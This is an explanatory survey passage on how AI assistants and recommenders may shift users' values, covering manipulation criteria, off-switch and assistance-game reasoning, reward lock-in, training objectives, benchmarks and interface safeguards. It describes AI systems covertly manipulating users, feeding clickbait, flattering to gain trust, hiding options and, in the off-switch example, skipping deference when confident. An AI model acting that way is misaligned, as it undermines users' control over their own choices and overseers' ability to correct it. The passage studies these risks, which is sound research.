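In a series of posts on the value change problem that includes *1. Premise one* (2023), AI alignment researcher Nora Ammann compares people who all come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and listens attentively for weeks until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Since both end up with the same taste, the problem with Elsa's change must lie in the process. Ammann proposes that a change is more legitimate the more the person determines it themselves and can slow, stop or redirect it. Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system supplies one video after another, falls between Daniel and Elsa.

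This test is more practical than the others because developers can examine the process behind a change without deciding whether jazz is good or which version of Finley to believe. It also protects legitimate changes. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones, so an assistant that held people to their old values could also fail the test.

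Ammann presents the proposal as a starting point, and it has gaps. New parents can't stop halfway, though few people would call their change of values illegitimate. A stricter version of the test, which requires a change to be open and to work through reasons, would exclude Daniel, because he came to love jazz by listening to it rather than through argument. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the related example of graphic pictures of what smoking does, which may give smokers no new information but are not clearly manipulative.

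Some troubling cases, such as that of the 50 analysts, also do not count as a loss of control under the stricter version. The analysts heard honest reasons and could have rejected them, but a coin flip had decided which side their agents argued.

Sharma and colleagues used a working version of this test to study real Claude conversations. They told their rating model not to count a change as distortion if the user reflected on the AI's view, integrated it thoughtfully and felt that it represented their own values. They also excluded cases in which the AI helped users articulate values they already held. These exceptions are sensible, but they depend on what users say during the conversation, and someone whose values an assistant has thoroughly reshaped may sound just like someone who has learned something. This may be one reason the study detected no actualised distortion of value judgments.

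### Manipulation by a system that may have no plan

Most people would say that Elsa's cult manipulated her. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. Carroll, Chan and colleagues break the idea into four parts:

- **Incentive:** influencing the person would increase the system's reward in training.
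- **Intent:** the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves the person worse off.

None of these criteria is easy to apply alone. A system may have an incentive to manipulate people but never learn to act on it, and an untrained system could in principle manipulate someone by chance. Making organ donation the default greatly increases the number of donors, partly because people don't bother to opt out, but it is debatable whether that harms anyone.

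Whether the influence is covert seems to matter more. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. But people may not know how a system was trained, how it chooses, or that it is operating at all, and it's unclear which kind of ignorance matters. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) describes covertness as a good proxy for manipulation that fails in some cases. The biased writing assistants may be one such case, since they shifted attitudes even among people whom experimenters had warned about the bias.

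Manipulation doesn't require lies. Someone can keep a person off a plane by telling them about recent crashes that really happened. We usually judge people who do this by what they were trying to achieve, which is hard to establish for a trained system. Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe a causal test of intention by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Roughly, an agent intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to turn out better according to its own world model and utility function.

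A conventional chess program passes this test because its programmers can read the value it assigned to each move. A language model has no such list. Its training adjusts a large set of numbers until its answers score well, and anything it represents about its users or its aims is implicit in those numbers. The training score can't be treated as the model's utility function, since the model may learn habits that scored well without learning to pursue the score. It may also represent the world in categories that don't match human ones such as "belief" and "preference", in which case even a researcher who could see inside it might not recognize that it was planning to influence someone.

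Researchers can look for intent in behaviour instead, by changing what an action achieves and seeing whether the system adapts. If an assistant switches from flattery to frightening statistics when flattery stops working, it seems to be aiming at what flattery used to achieve. But a model with fixed parameters may not adapt until its developers retrain it, so a failure to adapt would be weak evidence that it lacks intent.

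Leaving intent out of the definition also has a drawback, because a system that tried something covert and harmful once, at random, would count as a manipulator. But Finley is in the same position whether or not the feed acted with intent.

### Preferences that people make up as they choose

All of these tests seem to assume that people have preferences before an AI system interferes, but much research in psychology and economics suggests that they often don't. *Constructive Alignment* reviews work by Slovic, Lichtenstein, Bettman and others, who found that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably if they hear how many patients survive than if they hear how many die, although the figures are equivalent. People may also rank the same options differently depending on whether they choose between them, rate them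 or put a price on them. If every way of asking helps produce the answer, there may be no original preference for an AI system to distort.

The objection is strongest for minor or unfamiliar choices. People come to value an option more after choosing it, but *Constructive Alignment* reports that this happens mostly when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain. It also describes preferences as layered, with abstract values lasting much longer than momentary wants. Ruth, the teacher looking for a new job, may have no settled view of how much extra pay would make up for a longer commute, but she already cares about her father before anyone mentions him.

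Even where the objection holds, influence can still be harmful. If people form a preference while choosing, whoever arranges the choice has more power over them than if they had arrived with their minds made up. Protecting their control then means protecting their part in forming the preference.

People can own this process even if they didn't start it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon points out that a desire might belong to someone because of its role in their life or its relation to their other desires, rather than because they freely adopted it. A patient can ask for both the survival rate and the death rate, notice that their feelings change, and decide which comparison matters. Ruth can sleep on a job offer, talk to her father, and reject a ranking that no longer seems right to her afterward. Both end up with new preferences, but they have tested them against the rest of what they care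 about. This reply has a limit, because *Constructive Alignment* treats measuring a preference as a way of shaping it, so asking people how they want AI to influence them could shape their answers too.

### One decision, five methods

Suppose that Ruth plans to leave teaching for a laboratory job, and her AI assistant talks her out of it. The assistant's method differs in each version of the story, but the outcome is the same: she stays at her school part-time, has her evenings free for her father, and is glad a year later that she stayed.

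| What the assistant does | Would Ruth have approved beforehand? | Is it open? | Does it work through reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says she should stay, explains why, and gives the best case for leaving | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Tells her only true stories of people who regretted leaving | Probably not | No | Yes, but one-sided ones |
| Responds warmly when she mentions teaching and coolly when she mentions laboratories | No | No | No |
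| Does the same because she asked it to discourage rash plans without telling her when | Yes | Partly | No |
| Hides laboratory vacancies until she decides the work would have bored her | No | No | No |

The other three tests are not in the table because they give the same result in every row. Ruth always departs from the baseline, since she would otherwise have left. She always endorses the change, and it fits her deeper concern for her father. These tests can't distinguish frank advice from hidden vacancies. Harm is also equally hard to find in every row, and if the developers trained the assistant to keep users content, its incentive is the same in every row too. Elster's point about reversal would help with the hidden vacancies. If Ruth saw them now and wanted to apply, her contentment probably came from the lack of options.

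The tests agree most about the frank advice, which passes all of them except the baseline. They would also agree about the hidden vacancies if Ruth found out and was furious, because she would reject the change both before and after it, and the process would be objectionable too. If she remains glad, the change passes the test of later endorsement but fails those of her earlier wishes and of the process. Her endorsement should carry little weight here, because the assistant helped to produce it by concealing what she needed to judge the change.

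Ruth asked to be discouraged secretly, so she endorsed the influence in advance, but it is not open. Her permission seems enough if she remembers giving it and can withdraw it. The true but one-sided stories are harder to judge. A friend who had left teaching and regretted it might tell her similar stories, but she would know the friend's view and could ask someone else.

A different outcome would produce a conflict between Ruth's earlier and later judgments that no change of method could remove. Suppose Ruth and her assistant discuss her life openly for a year, with good arguments on both sides, and she concludes that she has given too much of it to her father. She could see and stop the process that changed her mind, and she is content with the result, but it would have appalled her when the conversation began.

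## Changing what AI systems are trained to pursue

Training an assistant for Ruth requires a score based on someone's preferences, so the developer has to decide in advance whether to use the preferences she had before the year of conversations or the ones she had after it. The assistant did well if it is scored on her later preferences, but if it is scored on her earlier ones, it should have avoided a change that would have appalled her at the start.

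### Machines that learn what people want

Russell proposes a machine that remains uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) formalises this idea as what is now usually called an assistance game. The person and the machine receive the same payoff, but only the person knows the reward function that determines it.

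Suppose Ruth's assistant assigns equal probability to her caring most about free evenings and her caring most about pay. She then turns down a well-paid job with late shifts. If someone who cared most about evenings would turn down such a job 90 per cent of the time, and someone who cared most about pay would do so 20 per cent of the time, the assistant should put the chance that she cares most about evenings at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or 82 per cent.

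Uncertainty about what people want also gives a machine a reason to let them stop it, as *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) showed. Suppose an assistant can accept a job for Ruth, and estimates a 60 per cent chance that the job is worth 10 points to her and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Accepting is worth 2 points on average, and declining is worth 0. But if the assistant asks Ruth first, and she knows whether the job is good for her, she will accept it only if it is, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average.

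This advantage can disappear when the machine is nearly certain and the person makes mistakes. If the assistant is 99 per cent sure that the job is good, accepting it is worth 9.8 points, but asking Ruth is worth only 9.4 if she chooses wrongly 5 per cent of the time.

Both calculations assume that the assistant can't change the job's value to Ruth. Suppose it can spend a week praising the job, after which she will value it at 10 points whatever she thought before. If the score is based on her new preferences, praising the job and then asking is worth 10 points, compared with 6 for an honest question. If the score is based on her original preferences, praising the job first is worth only 2 points, because she will then accept a bad job as readily as a good one. The assistance game therefore discourages persuasion only if the score is based on preferences that the assistant can't change.

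The machine has to infer those preferences from behaviour, and how it does so depends on assumptions about how people choose. Most methods assume that people pick better options more often and know what they are choosing between. Carroll and colleagues point out that such a method could lead a machine to infer that a weak chess player wants to lose. The machine also needs to allow for false beliefs. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* (Langley, Cirstea and colleagues, 2022) describes a classic test in which Anne moves an object while Sally is away, and children have to say where Sally will look for it. Four-year-olds typically understand that she will look where she left it. A machine that ignored her false belief might infer that she wants to search the empty place.

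Better models of people would reduce these errors, but Carroll and colleagues cite proofs that no general method can recover both a person's preferences and their biases from behaviour. A system that has changed the person must also separate its own influence from those preferences and biases. If an assistant praises a job to Ruth for a week and she accepts it, her acceptance looks the same as it would if she had wanted the job all along.

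### Six ways to choose whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues used their dynamic-reward model, in which a person's reward function can change, to compare eight training objectives. Two of them, one scoring by the person's preferences at the time and the other by their final preferences, favoured converting Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The other six are designed to avoid this.

Let *r*ₜ(θ) be the score that a person in cognitive state θ would give to step *t*. As before, θ₀ is the person's initial state and θₜ their state at step *t*. Let P₀ be the probability of an event if the system does nothing. The table gives each objective, averaged over chance, and what its best policy does in three cases. The first is Bob, starting with his original views. The second is Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate being one. The third is the reader of a news feed. The feed can show ordinary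 news, which counts as doing nothing, or clickbait, which earns more at first but makes the reader lose trust in the feed.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Bob | Derek | News reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | Σ *r*ₜ(θ₀) | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Always clickbait |
| Natural development | Σ P₀(θₜ = θ) × *r*ₜ(θ), over all *t* and θ | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Always clickbait |
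| No influence | Σ *r*ₜ(θₜ), with the chances of every sequence of states the same as under P₀ | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Ordinary news |
| Short horizon | *r*ₜ(θₜ) for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait until trust is gone |
| Privileged preferences | Σ *r*ₜ(θ\*), for one chosen state θ\* | Depends on θ\* | Depends on θ\* | Depends on θ\* |
| Agreed improvement | Σ *r*ₜ(θ) at least as high as under inaction for every reachable θ | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Ordinary news |

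Training a system to satisfy only a person's initial preferences, ignoring any later change, rewards the system for keeping those preferences in place. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if the user was about to question them. Similarly, if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when training began, the best policy under this objective would keep him one, and would convert him again if he recovered. Retraining the system later might not help, because by then Bob would ask for more of the same.

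Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, and illustrate it with the cooking game Overcooked. A person and a robot share a kitchen, and the person at first enjoys only delivering finished plates. Handling an onion would make them enjoy onions more, which would help the team because each dish needs three. A robot that serves the person's initial preferences blocks them from picking up an onion, because they might come to enjoy it. A robot that serves whatever preferences they have at the time has the opposite incentive, so it blocks the plates until the person gives up and learns to like onions. The researchers reasoned through these cases but did not test them on players.

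Derek's case shows that the initial objective can also push people away from the preferences it serves. The assistant makes him a poet because his original self approves of every step. It would do this no matter how much his later self hated the result, because the total doesn't include his later self's scores.

**Natural development.** To avoid lock-in, a system could score each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without it. If Bob would have outgrown a hobby at thirty, the system stops catering to it then. But this gives up any improvement the person would not have made alone. It also doesn't help Derek, who would still have longed to be a poet without the system, so the assistant would still try to make him one. Nor does it help the news reader. Someone who had seen only ordinary news would still trust the feed and want to click on its clickbait, so the system shows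 clickbait to a reader who stopped trusting the feed long ago.

**No influence.** The system could instead maximise satisfaction at the time while leaving the person to develop exactly as they would have without it. This protects both Bob and Derek, but in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy it allows is to do nothing. The constraint is this strict because θ includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Even a maths tutor would violate it.

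A system with **a short horizon**, one that cares only about the next step, has no reason to accept a loss now to make a person easier to satisfy later, which is the trade that made Bob's conversion worthwhile. It also can't learn a kind of influence that takes more steps than it considers. But it ignores the later losses that influence can cause, too. Suppose a trusting reader earns the system 8 points for clickbait and 5 for ordinary news, but clickbait destroys that trust, and a reader without it earns the system 2 points for news and none for clickbait. A system that looks one step ahead starts with clickbait and then switches to news, earning 8 + 2 + 2 = 12 points over three steps. Showing ordinary news at every step would have earned 15.

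A system that plans for all three steps scores even higher, earning 18 points by showing news twice and then clickbait. It keeps the reader's trust until the last step, when losing it can no longer lower the score. This matches the best long-term policy in the researchers' version of the example. Making a system plan further ahead therefore reduces the clickbait problem but makes slow conversion more attractive, so a developer needs to know which is the greater danger in a particular product.

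**Privileged preferences.** A developer could decide that one version of the person is the right judge, such as the sober one or the one who knows more and has thought longer. A good choice gives a good result, but somebody has to make it, because no general formula can. Bob's feed and Diana's fitness trainer have identical numbers, so any formula that sides with the original Bob also sides with the tired Diana. The developer must also find out what an idealised person would want without being able to ask one. Even a good choice doesn't prevent influence, since the ambitious Derek would still send himself into poetry.

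### Why agreement may leave only inaction

The last objective in the table is the one that Carroll and colleagues designed for cases where influence is welcome. A policy qualifies only if every version of the person that the system could bring about rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

E[Σ *r*ₜ(θ) | π] ≥ E[Σ *r*ₜ(θ) | π₀] for every reachable θ

Here E is the average over chance outcomes, π is the policy and π₀ is inaction. The system picks a qualifying policy only if every other qualifying policy that is better for one version is worse for another.

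Inaction always qualifies because it is compared with itself, and often it is the only option that does. The original Bob vetoes a single exposure to conspiracy theories because it leaves him 110 points worse off than inaction. Diana's tired self likewise vetoes the trainer, no matter how enthusiastic her energetic self is.

The more ways a system can change people, the more vetoes it faces. If Ruth's assistant could turn her into someone who hated advice, that version of her could veto its advice, even if the assistant never made that change. *Constructive Alignment* makes the related criticism that the rule would probably recommend inaction in most real settings. Carroll and colleagues accept that their rule is conservative. They add that if a system can do nothing that every version of its users would accept, its developers should perhaps ask whether to build it.

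The rule can also be too permissive. In another of the researchers' examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so an AI system can get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. Every version of Charlie wants at least two units, so every version prefers this plan to inaction. Yet by his own standards at the time, his score falls from −1 to −5 a day, because he is now worried and still misses his target. The anxiety doesn't count against the plan, because an anxious Charlie is equally anxious whichever outcome he judges. Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess, which seems too lenient.

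### Penalising a shift or ignoring its rewards

A developer who finds these rules too strict could allow some influence but charge for it. The general form is

score = engagement − λ × predicted shift

where λ sets the price. Suppose one video earns 8 points of engagement and shifts a user's preferences by 3 points, while another earns 6 and shifts them by half a point. The system prefers the second video if λ is above 0.8 and the first if λ is below it. No data can supply the right value of λ, because it expresses how bad a shift is.

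In the recommender simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, a penalty of this kind made the system score about 30 per cent lower when judged by users' preferences at the time, but much higher when judged by their initial preferences.

A company would have to predict the shifts in users' preferences. The researchers did this by using records of past users to learn how preferences change, and by inferring each user's hidden preferences from that user's history. The method assumes that the link between preferences and clicks is known, that people in the same state of mind change in similar ways, and that the records cover what the new system will do. The last assumption is the weakest, because a recommender that has found a new way to influence people will behave in ways the records don't cover.

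In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose that developers mark part of the world, such as a user's preferences, as "delicate", and train the system only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through that part. Suppose an angry political video earns 3 clicks now and 6 more later because it leaves the viewer angrier, while a cookery video earns 4 clicks now and none later. Ordinary training favours the political video by 9 clicks to 4. If the developer excludes the 6 clicks that come from the change in the viewer, training favours the cookery video by 4 to 3.

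Their main result is theoretical: a system trained this way has no incentive to control the delicate part, but it can still change it. If the political video earned 5 clicks immediately, the system would choose it, and the viewer would become angrier as a side effect. A penalty would at least count that change. Removing the 6 clicks also requires a causal model of what the viewer would have clicked on without the change, which is about as hard to obtain as a prediction of the shift.

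Carroll and colleagues group both methods with the objective based on natural development, since both rely on how the person would have turned out otherwise. If they are right, both methods have the same problem in Derek's case, because removing any reward for changing him does not weaken his original wish to be a poet.

### Training for a wider range of choices

A system could avoid choosing among a person's preferences by helping them reach whatever they turn out to want. In this literature, empowerment is a measure of how much a person's actions determine what happens next. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between actions *A* and resulting states *S*′:

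empowerment = max I(*A*; *S*′)

If Ruth has four jobs to choose from and gets whichever she picks, her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If her assistant hides two of them, it falls to 1 bit. If an employer ignores her choice and assigns jobs by lottery, her empowerment is 0, however many jobs there are.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Their coding assistant learns to fill in text it can confidently predict and to stop where the next step is uncertain, on the theory that the programmer's decisions matter there. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions than the alternative, and participants accepted a larger share of them. In separate tests, simulated programmers also solved difficult problems at a higher rate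 with its help.

Here the objective led an assistant to do less and leave more to the person, and participants liked it. But a test with 18 people writing code is limited evidence for such a broad idea. Predictability is also only a rough guide to what matters. A programmer may copy the same insecure line into every project, and an assistant that filled it in would remove the programmer's last chance to reconsider it. The participants' approval is also weak evidence, for the same reason Alice's was.

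Helping one person can also reduce what others can do. In *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner tested an assistant in simple simulated worlds with more than one person. When the assistant maximised its main user's empowerment, it could substantially reduce another person's influence and rewards. Training it to empower everyone jointly eased the problem but left the main user with less reward.

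Even for one person, the formula leaves out the kind of loss that matters most here, because it measures which states Ruth can reach but not which ones she wants. An assistant could keep all four jobs open to her but persuade her that only one is worth having, and her empowerment would still be 2 bits. *Constructive Alignment* therefore argues that a measure of empowerment has to include what happens to people's beliefs and preferences. Nobody yet has a tested way of doing this.

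### Rules for how preferences may develop

*Constructive Alignment* starts from the view that AI systems will influence what people want whatever developers do, so developers should aim to govern that influence. The proposed system maximises its best estimate of a person's wellbeing over time, subject to constraints on how the person may change. The framework separates the system's actions from the design of the interaction, meaning how the system frames options or asks questions. Researchers could then ask whether a shift in someone's preferences came from what the system learned or from an interface its designers chose.

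The first constraint is inner coherence. People have momentary wants, practical goals, commitments and values, and these can conflict. The system may not cause more than a set amount of conflict among them over time. This would count against an assistant that encouraged Ruth to put a salary ahead of her father. But the constraint is met whichever of two conflicting wants the system removes. Alice wanted fast food and wanted to be healthy, and her assistant ended the conflict by soothing her until she no longer wanted to be healthy.

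Reflective endorsement requires that people do not reject what happened to them, judging by the preferences they end up with. This is the test of later approval again, and Alice would pass it.

Much therefore depends on bounded influence. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance at step *t* between the person's average preferences under the system and under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The system must satisfy

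Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B* and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step

where *B* is a total budget and δ a limit for each step. With *B* at zero, this comes close to the rule against any influence, and a larger budget leaves room for a tutor. It could stop Alice's assistant if *B* were small enough.

The formulas need work, however. The first limit counts a lasting change again at every step, so a half-point shift that lasts 20 steps uses up 10 points of the budget. The second is meant to control how fast preferences change, but it restricts how far they are from the baseline at each moment. Both limits compare averages, so they can also miss large changes in opposite directions. For example, a system equally likely to move someone 10 points towards either of two political parties would pass because the average would stay the same.

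A constraint on epistemic integrity requires that a person's factual errors about matters that shape their preferences not grow, on average, from one step to the next. This is the most practical of the constraints because developers can often check facts. It would forbid an assistant from giving Ruth false beliefs about the job market, but it would not require the assistant to correct false beliefs she already had.

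The last principle, which has no formula, is that when the system is unsure what a person wants, it should favour keeping their options open, including the option of changing their mind.

The proposal reports no experiments and does not specify how to measure preferences, conflict or error. It also sets no values for *B*, δ or the other tolerances, which determine what the system may do. The proposal acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where the person's existing course is itself harmful, as in addiction. Its advantage over Carroll and colleagues' stricter rules is that a developer can permit some influence without permitting all of it. Someone must still judge which influence is acceptable, but that judgment is now expressed as numbers that a regulator or a user could see and dispute.

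### Measuring whether assistants support people's control

A new training objective is of little use unless someone can check how the resulting system behaves. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests AI assistants for six behaviours that should support human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to deliberately shape their future by acting in their environment.

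For each behaviour, a language model wrote 3,000 possible user messages, and the researchers narrowed these to a varied set of 500. Another model, OpenAI's o3, graded the assistants' replies. Each reply started with 10 points and lost some for each listed fault. In one test, a statistics student asked for help working out why a measure kept falling, but didn't want to be told the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked guiding questions, suggested an experiment and kept all 10 points. Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer outright and scored 0, the minimum, because its deductions came to 18 points.

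The researchers tested 25 models and converted the scores to percentages.

| Behaviour | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about missing information | 24.2% | GPT-5 (Thinking), 81.4% | Claude 3 Haiku, 0.0% |
| Respects the user's unusual values | 42.1% | Llama 4 Scout, 66.9% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), 14.5% |
| Corrects misinformation | 39.6% | GPT-5 (Thinking), 85.3% | o3-mini, 12.6% |
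| Leaves important decisions to the user | 39.2% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80.5% | GPT-4.1 mini, 2.1% |
| Encourages learning | 33.5% | Claude 4.1 Opus, 62.0% | Claude 3 Haiku, 8.9% |
| Keeps social boundaries | 33.0% | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 93.5% | Grok 3, 9.2% |

No model did well at everything. Among developers, Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on respecting users' values. When a user asked a model to make a major life decision for them, it typically expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

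More capable models did not reliably score higher. Asking about missing information became common in the newest models from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. But the scores of Anthropic's models for keeping social boundaries, including declining to become a user's partner or financial adviser, fell from about 90 per cent in the Claude 3.5 generation to between 12 and 24 per cent in the Claude 4 generation. Developers had already built models that scored well, and Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that there may be incentives not to keep doing so, though their data can't show why the scores fell. The newest models tested date from August 2025, so the table is a poor guide to the assistants people use now.

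The grading seems fairly dependable. Three other models ranked 20 of the assistants in nearly the same order as o3 did. In addition, 468 people graded 900 of the replies. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, o3 scored 0.58 against the people's average grade, while individual people scored only 0.32 against the average of the others. The 0.32 also shows how much people differ about what supports agency.

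It is less clear whether the tests measure the right things. To avoid politics and religion, the researchers gave users eccentric values, such as a fondness for palindromes, and checked whether the assistant pushed them towards money or other conventional benefits instead. An assistant that respects a user's fondness for palindromes may still talk Ruth out of caring for her father. Each test is also only a single message, while most of the influence described so far builds up over a conversation or longer.

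Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against training models to raise the scores. An assistant could gain points by asking a question before every answer, which would annoy an experienced user who had left out details on purpose. The scores also measure only what assistants say, so the researchers propose randomised trials to test whether the replies leave people with more control. In a school trial, for example, some students would use an assistant that encourages learning and others one that gives the answer.

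## Redesigning the interaction and setting rules for it

Developers can also leave a trained model alone and change how people use it. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practise maths with one of two chatbots or with none. Both ran on GPT-4, but one had instructions, prepared with teachers, to give hints instead of full solutions. Compared with students who had no chatbot, practice scores were 48 per cent higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127 per cent higher with the one that gave hints, partly because that chatbot's instructions included the correct answers. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without one. Students who had received hints did about as well as those who had practised without a chatbot.

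The trial measured the students' skill but not their preferences. But most proposals for protecting people's control over their decisions are based on the same idea, that the interface should leave some of the thinking to the person.

### Making people think first

People who see an AI's answer before forming their own view may never form one to compare with it. Cognitive forcing functions are interface features that make people think about a question or examine advice before accepting it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them on 199 people who had to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient. Some participants had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it.

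These obstacles made people less likely to follow wrong advice than when they immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the drawback as a less convenient or satisfying interaction. A 30-second wait before each of 40 answers a day also adds up to 20 minutes. A company that judged the feature by user ratings would probably remove it.

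Asking people for their view before showing them the AI's can also make them too stubborn. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, so the procedure did not help them tell when to defer to it. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

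Recording an answer also does not protect people from influence that builds up. Glickman and Sharot's participants answered first and still absorbed the network's bias, and many of the analysts abandoned a side they had already taken. If Ruth looks back at what she wrote, she can see whether her answer has changed, but not whether the change was an improvement.

### Sources, uncertainty and rival answers

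An assistant can show where its claims come from, so that people can check them, and how sure it is, so that they know when to check. Explanations alone are a poor substitute for this information. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people rely more on AI without improving the joint accuracy of the person and the AI. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) reviews 27 articles on harmful designs and reports that people tend to think a system is more capable if it explains itself, whatever the explanation contains.

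Plain expressions of doubt can help users judge an AI system's answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and answered more accurately than when it expressed no doubt. Impersonal wording, such as "it's not clear", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Small differences in phrasing therefore matter, and a developer who wants users to feel confident in the product has a reason to choose the impersonal wording.

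These displays work best for facts, such as whether a laboratory's shifts end at five. But Ruth could follow every link, find every statement accurate, and still have read only about salaries.

Presenting the case for each option addresses one-sided emphasis more directly. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), Si and colleagues had 80 people judge whether factual claims were true. Participants who read a language model's explanation were faster than those who read retrieved passages and about as accurate, but the explanation misled them when it was wrong. When the model explained both why a claim might be true and why it might be false, participants relied on it less blindly. However, they were still not significantly more accurate than those who read the retrieved passages, and they had two explanations to read instead of one.

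The same design would probably have weakened the effect in the analysts' trial, because every analyst would have read the case for both methods. Herdagdelen and colleagues did not test this. An assistant that presents rival options also has to choose which ones to include, so Ruth could read a balanced comparison of two laboratory jobs that leaves out part-time teaching.

### Letting people set what they hand over

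Delegation settings would let Ruth decide in advance which parts of her job search to do herself. She might let her assistant find vacancies and draft letters but forbid it to rank jobs. Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. The survey covered 45 tasks that people might delegate to AI in nine areas of life, and each person judged one task from each area. People were more willing to automate communication and travel than work or matters of physical and mental health. Many wanted "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the task but a person stays involved or has the final say.

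Ruth already has the final say, but she lost her full view of the vacancies at a stage that people in the survey were often happy to hand over. A useful setting would therefore have to cover filtering and ranking as well as approval. The survey shows what people would choose for themselves, but it did not test whether those choices would keep them in control.

People who trusted the agent more also wanted more automation. That is sensible if the agent has earned their trust, but Cheng and colleagues found that a sycophantic AI gains trust by agreeing with people. Ruth could tighten her settings in January, then relax them in June because her assistant had flattered her. Making her wait before looser settings take effect would give her time to reconsider, as would asking her to choose again from scratch every few months. Both measures would annoy people whose trust was justified.

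Users also have to be able to find a setting. Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia describe a 2023 study of ChatGPT users who wanted to keep their chat history without letting OpenAI train on it. They could do so only through a request form hidden in a help page, and none of the participants managed it, so the default applied to all of them.

### Training the user

Interface measures depend on companies to install them. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose teaching people habits they can use with any assistant. Their target is metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking and deciding what to do about it, for example whether to keep searching, check a claim or act. They choose four moments for intervention and attach a simple rule to each:

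- **Before starting:** decide whether the AI is to be a tool, an adviser or a brainstorming partner, and consult an independent source if the decision has real consequences.
- **On feeling very confident:** ask for the strongest counterargument, or for the same content in another style, and compare reactions.
- **Over days and weeks:** treat repeated rephrasing of one question as a signal to stop or to ask for alternatives.
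- **Before acting:** make a check in proportion to the stakes, and wait a set time if they are high.

People could also build some of these rules into the system, for instance by instructing the assistant to always offer a dissenting view. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues call this self-nudging. It saves people from remembering the rule, and it suits the problem well because they decide which way the assistant influences them.

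The rules about checking and waiting seem the most promising, because they don't require people to notice anything about their own minds. The rule about confidence is weaker. Analysts who followed their agent closely were about as confident as those who did not, so the rule would not have alerted the ones who needed it. People who are drifting slowly may also never feel the sudden certainty meant to prompt them. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues leave all four interventions for future experiments, and they warn that the benefits of such training may fade with repeated use.

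Self-reflection tools are meant to help people notice drift. *PAUSE* (Ul Alam, 2026) describes a free website where users answer questions about their past two weeks of AI use in reasoning, creativity, learning and communication. Each answer is scored from 0 to 4, and the average for each area is converted to a scale of 0 to 100. Someone whose seven answers in one area were 3, 2, 4, 1, 2, 3 and 2 would average 2.43 and score 61, which the site labels a moderate sign of offloading. The cutoffs between labels are round numbers and were not set by comparing many people's scores.

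Ul Alam says there is no evidence that the tool is reliable or valid. The tool is meant to raise awareness, but he also concludes from earlier research that awareness alone does not seem to protect people. The questions are about how much thinking a person hands over, so Alice could score low on all four areas and still have stopped caring about her health.

A rival measure, the Offloading Score of Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), uses records of behaviour instead of memory to estimate how much effort a person has passed to the AI. Ul Alam reports that its creators validated it with 40 software developers. But it too measures effort, and programming is easier to record than a change of mind.

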